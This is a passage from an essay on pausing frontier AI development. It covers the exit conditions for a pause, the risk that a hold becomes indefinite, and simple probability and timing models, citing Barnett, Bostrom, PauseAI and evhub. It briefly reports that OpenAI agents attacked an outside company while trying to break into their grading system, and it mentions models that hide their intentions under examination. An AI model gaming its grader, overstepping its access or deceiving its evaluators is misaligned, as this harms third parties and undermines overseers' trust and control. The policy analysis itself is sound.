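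### Ready, or just finished writing

Both short moratoria ended when officials or scientists issued documents, but one document had more substance than the other. The Asilomar participants still knew very little about the hazards in 1975. Berg and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how infectious a bacterium or virus might be if it carried DNA from higher organisms, and little was known about whether laboratory strains could survive outside the laboratory. If the 1974 letter had required scientists to understand the danger before resuming, they could not honestly have resumed.

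The scientists had made some progress on containment, however. They had agreed which experiments needed which precautions, and they expected weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory to become available soon. Laboratories then had to follow rules that hadn't existed before the moratorium. The world was somewhat readier, mostly in that it had a plan for proceeding without knowing the risks. The National Library of Medicine says that three decades of the research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic pathogen. This is good evidence that the original danger was smaller than people feared, but weaker evidence that the guidelines would have protected anyone if the danger had been large.

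The pause on gain-of-function research is weaker evidence that a moratorium produces readiness. Between 2014 and 2017 the US government consulted widely and set up a new form of review. The pause ended because HHS issued the framework for that review, as the exit condition required. Five years later, government auditors could not tell clearly how the review worked, and a new administration soon stopped the research again. The exit condition was too easy, since officials could meet it with a policy that didn't work well.

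The 2026 policy sets a slightly better condition for borderline research, because it requires both the guidance and the independent review body that the guidance describes. An AI exit condition could also require the new regulator to pass a test such as the planted-faults exercise. Officials would still control most of what had to be done, as they did in 1976 and 2017, but they couldn't end the hold just by publishing the rules.

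## Whether readiness conditions would delay resumption indefinitely

An exit condition that officials can't satisfy with paperwork alone makes it harder to end a capability hold too early, but also harder to end it at all. Some people who want the world to prepare for stronger AI oppose societal exit conditions for this reason. They expect the hold to become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

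The objection to readiness conditions has four premises. The conditions are vague, so someone can always claim that one is still unmet. Several must be met at once, so a single failure prolongs the hold on scaling. Some of the people who could meet the conditions benefit from the hold and would rather block them. Finally, during the delay, people go without the cures and wealth that stronger AI might provide.

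The first three premises are reasons to expect a long hold, and the fourth is a reason to regret one. But a hold can last because the danger remains, or because rules and politics keep it in place after the danger has passed. The objection is much stronger against the second kind of delay, and people who argue about "indefinite" pauses often mean different kinds.

### How a temporary hold could become permanent

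In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) put the chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%. By advanced AI he meant AI that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He didn't calculate the range, and it is too wide to show much more than that he took the possibility seriously.

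He described three ways this could happen. Governments could ban the technology outright. They could extend a temporary pause, as Germany did when a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 became part of a phase-out. Or they could regulate so strictly that building advanced AI would be legal but impractical.

Barnett expected a temporary pause to be extended by default, because he knew of no way to prove that a new AI system is safe. If the main worry is a model that hides its intentions even under close examination, passing more tests may not show that it is safe. He doubted that developers could meet a standard of proof within decades. People with other reasons to oppose AI, such as fear for their jobs, could also take over a pause that safety researchers had started.

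Governments could also extend a hold because they fear a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. Chips keep improving during a hold unless governments stop that too, so extending it could make the jump larger. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes a calculation by Nora Belrose that better hardware alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty.

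Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes how people who sincerely intend to resume might still postpone whenever the date arrives, like someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. This can happen even if each person is consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades. By the time those decades are over, other healthy people have replaced them and want to wait a few decades too.

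Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A company that pauses alone has to reconsider when a rival catches up, but a tightly enforced global ban removes that pressure by stopping rivals too. This complicates the case for making international agreement an exit condition, because that condition makes sense only when a pause binds the main rivals, and such a pause is also the easiest to prolong.

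There is some tension in Barnett's argument, because he also thinks a long ban would be very hard to sustain. Countries can't agree to abolish tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban might gain far more than a tax haven does. Training also gets cheaper. He estimated that training human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban raised the price of computer hardware by 1,000%, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade. He concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

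A commenter on Barnett's essay replied that people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting that. If so, a pause that runs too long is more likely to collapse than to last forever. Collapse is a different danger from indefinite delay, and it could be worse than an orderly end because the least cautious countries would probably leave first.

One part of Barnett's case is weaker now than when he wrote it. He argued that the arguments for an AI catastrophe were abstract and had little to do with how real systems behaved, and he pointed to GPT-4's good grasp of human morality. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked an outside company while trying to get into the system that was grading them. The attack gives people in 2026 a better reason to wait than they had in 2023, though it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely. Barnett's account of how bans persist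 doesn't depend on his view of catastrophe.

### Stating the conditions in advance

PauseAI answers that supporters of a pause can prevent an endless one by saying clearly when development should resume. It also says it wants to stop only the largest general models, so narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer, could continue. This reduces the harm from delay, though by how much depends on how many of the hoped-for cures would need general models.

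Stating conditions in advance helps with vagueness, but PauseAI's conditions show that it may help with little else. The group says development should resume when developers can build provably safe AI. Elsewhere on the same page, it asks for a good enough consensus that people know how to align AIs, however powerful, and for systems for developing them carefully and democratically. A consensus can exist without a proof, so it isn't clear which standard applies. If the standard is proof, Barnett's doubt about whether anyone could meet it within decades remains unanswered.

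PauseAI (2024) accepts that resumption could be delayed indefinitely. It acknowledges that alignment may be unsolvable and says that "in that case, we should never allow training of such systems." A commenter on *Is pausing AI possible?* doubted that alignment has a well-defined end point, but still thought that any argument for a pause should include its conditions for resuming.

evhub (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, wanted developers and governments to write those conditions into responsible scaling policies, which commit a developer to stop scaling at certain capabilities until its safeguards catch up. Someone who has no resumption condition in mind, he argued, wants a stop and not a pause. He worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. In 2026 Anthropic loosened its pledge to halt dangerous work, so conditions that a company sets for itself can fail in the opposite way,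 by giving way before anyone meets them.

A reader called aaguirre replied to evhub that there should "not be a presumption that the pause will be temporary." Researchers might find that they don't know how to make the next generation safe, or that it can't be done. The developer should therefore have to show outside authorities that scaling is safe, and the pause should continue unless it does. If a company promises to pause only until it considers itself ready, competition puts pressure on it to decide that quickly.

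A long hold can be justified. If stronger models would still be likely to cause a catastrophe after ten years, building them then would be no better than building them in the first year. This argument is weaker for societal conditions, because a developer can provide evidence about its own model but not about what a foreign parliament will do.

### The chance of meeting five conditions together

Suppose a hold can end only when technical readiness and all four parts of societal readiness are in place: international agreement, government capacity, defenses and distributed power. Suppose also that each of the five has a 70% chance of being in place within five years, independently of the others. The chance that all five are in place by then is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Negotiators could therefore be fairly optimistic about every condition and still expect the hold to last more than five years. For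 a 70% chance of ending it within five years, each condition would have to be about 93% likely.

Allowing one of the five conditions to be missing raises the chance of meeting the requirement from about 17% to about 53%. Exactly one condition can be missing in five ways, each with probability 0.7⁴ × 0.3, which together add 36 percentage points.

Real conditions would be correlated. A competent government is more likely both to hire good auditors and to finish its cyber defenses, and a diplomatic crisis could delay several conditions at once. Suppose a favorable and an unfavorable political climate are equally likely, and that each condition has a 90% chance of being met in the first and a 50% chance in the second. Each condition still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five rises to 31%, while the chance of meeting at least four rises only slightly, to 55%. If a single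 cause determined whether every condition was met, both chances would be 70%.

Meeting some conditions might instead make others harder to meet. A powerful regulator could strengthen government capacity while making it harder to show that power is distributed. Two conditions that are each 70% likely have a 49% chance of both being met if they are independent, but only a 40% chance if they conflict as much as possible. If all five conflicted, the chance of meeting them all could fall to zero even though each still looked likely on its own.

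These calculations support predictions of a long hold better than predictions of an endless one. If the five conditions are independent and each has the same chance of being met every year until it is in place, the chance that all five are in place rises from 17% after five years to 62% after ten and 87% after fifteen. This assumes that conditions stay in place once met, which is optimistic for safeguards like DNA screening that each new generation of models could defeat.

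The hold will last forever only if at least one condition can never be met. Suppose there are five conditions, and each has an independent 10% chance of being impossible to meet, perhaps because someone with the power to block it always will. The chance that the hold never ends is then 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Setting a few conditions that nobody can block is therefore much less likely to make the hold permanent than setting many blockable ones, even if the blockable ones look easier to meet at first.

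### When waiting stops being worth it

Suppose resuming today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that work done during the hold halves this risk every *h* years. After *t* years the risk, in percent, is

R(*t*) = 20 × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Suppose also that each year of waiting is as bad as adding one percentage point to that risk. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than one point a year. The risk falls by R(*t*) × ln 2 ÷ *h* a year, or about 0.69 × R(*t*) ÷ *h*.

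If the risk halves every 3 years, it initially falls by about 4.6 points a year, so waiting is worthwhile. After 6.6 years, the risk is 4.3% and falling by one point a year, and it makes sense to resume. If the risk halves only every 15 years, it falls by 0.9 points a year at first and more slowly after that. Waiting is never worthwhile in that case, so under this calculation it makes sense to resume immediately, at a 20% risk.

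An exit condition usually sets a fixed standard instead. A rule of resuming once the risk is below 2% would keep the hold in place for about 10 years if the risk halves every 3 years, and about 50 years if it halves every 15. The two rules lead to similar decisions when research goes well but opposite ones when it goes badly.

The two rules diverge because the cost rule depends on how fast the risk is falling, and the 2% rule depends on how high it is. Slow research leaves the risk high, which favors waiting under the 2% rule. But it also means that another year achieves little, which favors resuming under the cost rule because that rule counts the harm of each year's delay. Adding that harm to the remaining risk gives a total for each rule. With fast progress, the total is about 11 points under the cost rule and 12 under the 2% rule, so the 2% rule leaves less risk for a slightly higher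 total. With slow progress, the totals are 20 and 52.

The answer depends heavily on the yearly cost of waiting, which the table varies.

| Rule for resuming | Risk halves every 3 years | Risk halves every 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each year of waiting costs 2.5 points | After 2.7 years | Immediately |
| Each year of waiting costs 1 point | After 6.6 years | Immediately |
| Each year of waiting costs 0.1 points | After 17 years | After 48 years |
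| Resume when the risk is below 2% | After 10 years | After 50 years |

Someone who cares about people alive now and expects AI to end most disease might count each year of delay as a loss of roughly one point. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or around 0.8% of the world's population. He uses a higher figure in his own model, a yearly death rate of 2.5% until superintelligence arrives, because the average person has about 40 years left to live. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone as safe from death as a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

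Under these assumptions, a person's life expectancy rises even if superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, compared with 40 without superintelligence. Few people would take that bet, and the result depends on assuming such a large gain. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

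When Bostrom allows for waiting, he finds the same pattern as in the simpler model. The wait is longest when risk falls at an intermediate rate, because very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting. With a 20% initial risk that halves every three years, his formula gives a wait of about 3.2 years and a remaining risk of 9.5%. With a 15-year halving time, it gives no wait.

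Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. That describes much of the paper fairly, but Bostrom also recommends being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, a view he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He argues that researchers would learn most once they had a system capable of superintelligence to study, so a few months at that stage might reduce the risk more than the same time earlier. If he is right, researchers would make slower progress during a long pause at a lower level of capability. But his plan requires developers to keep such a system contained while they study it, and the events of 2026 make it harder to assume they can.

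### What the timing model omits

The model's most important omission is the value of people who don't exist yet. As Barnett recounts, Bostrom argued two decades earlier that reducing the risk of human extinction by a single percentage point could justify a delay of over 10 million years, because so many people might live in the future. By that reasoning, a year's delay would be justified if it reduced the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Including this value in the model makes it worth waiting about 76 years if the risk halves every 3 years, and nearly 350 if it halves every 15.

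Barnett rejects the reasoning behind such long delays. Among other things, it assumes that nothing important is lost if different people replace everyone now alive, and that a long delay wouldn't make the eventual civilization worse. He finds the second assumption especially weak. If human values are fragile enough for a badly aligned AI to destroy them, centuries of cultural change might destroy them too. Someone who cares mainly about future people would also have to count other threats to humanity that advanced AI might reduce. If these threats added 0.1 points a year, the waits would be 17 and 48 years, close to what the 2% rule gives when progress is slow.

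*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) deliberately leaves out future generations. In a note on a forum version of the paper, Bostrom wrote that working out the best timeline overall would require considering important factors he hadn't covered. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the paper's short waiting times as his final opinion on how long humanity should wait.

The calculation also omits evasion, which favors a shorter hold. Suppose developers outside the hold add a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, and ending the hold would remove this risk. The harm from waiting is then 3 points a year, and the best wait with a three-year halving time falls from 6.6 years to 1.9. Holden Karnofsky's *We're not ready* warns that calls for a pause might produce only a partial one. Researchers could move to countries without restrictions, and a ban on large training runs might still permit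 better algorithms and more hardware. The risk of resuming could then rise during the hold instead of halving.

The model also assumes that everyone knows the risk. Bostrom examines a more realistic case in which researchers run occasional tests, and a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 10% of the time. That system would still pass ten independent tests in a row about 35% of the time, while one with a 2% risk would do so about 82% of the time. Ten passes are some evidence of safety but can't establish that the risk is below 2%, so a legal standard of 2% would depend mostly on judgment even though it looks precise.

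In Bostrom's testing model, the best policy is to go ahead early if the tests go well and to wait if they don't. This is one reason to prefer exit conditions to fixed dates, since a date set in advance can't be adjusted to the test results. But Bostrom doubts that governments could specify sensible criteria precisely enough in practice.

Finally, the model treats resumption as a single gamble, but developers would probably take many smaller ones and learn from each. It also assumes that waiting harms everyone equally, although old or sick people would lose more from a delay than young and healthy ones. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks than would be best for humanity. A 70-year-old head of state and a 20-year-old voter could therefore agree on every fact and still reasonably want the hold to end in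 different decades.

### Sunset dates and default rules

A sunset date ends the hold automatically unless the parties renew it. It is the most reliable protection against a hold that nobody can end, because people who want to block resumption can no longer do so by doing nothing. However, it doesn't ensure that the world is ready when the hold ends. In the example with five independent conditions, a five-year sunset would have an 83% chance of ending the hold with at least one condition unmet. Developers who dislike the conditions could also wait for the sunset date.

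Finke's proposal allows a two-year extension, but only if the parties agree to it. A longer initial term would leave more time for defenses that are slow to build, but would prolong the delay if researchers finish the technical work early. The sunset should therefore be the latest date for the pause to end, and the pause should end earlier if the conditions are already in place.

A default rule could treat the conditions differently instead of ending the whole hold. For instance, technical readiness could remain a requirement forever, while a societal condition still unmet after five years would become a duty to pursue alongside scaling. Blocking a treaty would then let an opponent delay resumption for at most five years. The drawback is that governments might neglect a condition they find inconvenient until it lapses.

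Another default would let the hold continue only if an independent panel named a specific remaining danger and gave evidence for it. This would end a hold that no longer served its purpose. But it reverses the burden of proof that aaguirre wanted, and it could fail to protect people against a danger that researchers suspect but can't yet demonstrate. The burden could reasonably stay with developers for questions about their own models and shift to supporters of the hold for other questions.

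If the hold continues by default when the parties fail to agree, governments that like it have a reason to stall, as developers do if it ends by default. Making the default a small, closely inspected increase in the capability limit might satisfy neither side fully, which would give both a reason to negotiate. However, some scaling would then go ahead before the world met every condition.

### Smaller steps and fewer conditions

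Raising the ceiling a little at a time limits how much anyone has to prove at once and gives researchers a new system to study. Suppose that fully resuming now carries a 20% risk, that each year of waiting does as much harm as one point of risk, and that without stronger models the risk halves only every 15 years. A small step adds one point of risk but lets researchers halve the larger risk every 5 years. The best wait after the step is then about 7.4 years, when the remaining risk is 7.2%. The step, the wait and the remaining risk total about 15.6 points, compared with 20 for resuming fully at once.

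This benefit disappears if a small step leads to a large jump in capability, as happened with Mythos. Many small steps could also add up to a long delay. Ten increases, each followed by a six-month assessment, would take five years even if every assessment went well. Barnett considers a very slow restart almost as bad as an indefinite pause. A hardwired pause would make small steps even slower, because even the first one would need new chips.

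Requiring fewer conditions is the simplest way to make a pause more likely to end. If each condition independently has a 70% chance of being in place after five years, the chance that all are in place is 49% with two conditions and 17% with five. Alaga and Schuett go further and let developers resume once they reach defined safety thresholds. Their scheme needs no treaty or national defense program, so nobody outside it could block resumption by refusing one. But it also does nothing to bring either about.

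*Pause For Thought*, an essay on a 2023 debate about pausing AI, includes the option of pausing only until a regulatory agency exists. One government could meet that condition by itself, although the agency it set up might not be competent. The essay also notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has presided over no major accident since 1975, largely because it prevented almost any new plants from being built. An AI agency could similarly end the pause formally and then refuse every application.

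Requiring any four of the five conditions would give a 53% chance of success within five years, but the missing one might be technical readiness. A better rule would require technical readiness and any three of the other four, which reduces the chance to 46%. Even then, the parties would be accepting in advance that one of those four might not be met, without knowing which. For example, a country with excellent auditors, defenses and treaties could resume while one person controlled its strongest models.

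Treating slow conditions as duties to carry out alongside scaling avoids this problem, because the drafters decide in advance which measures can be unfinished when scaling resumes. Cleaner air in ordinary buildings and faster vaccines are the obvious candidates among the biological defenses. Generous sharing of AI's economic gains could also continue after resumption, since it depends partly on gains that would come from stronger models.

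This gives up leverage, because scaling goes ahead even if the work doesn't. Governments could keep some pressure on by charging developers a yearly fee until the work is finished and using the money to fund it. The fee would be unfair to developers who couldn't make building owners install air filters, but it would cost them less than waiting.
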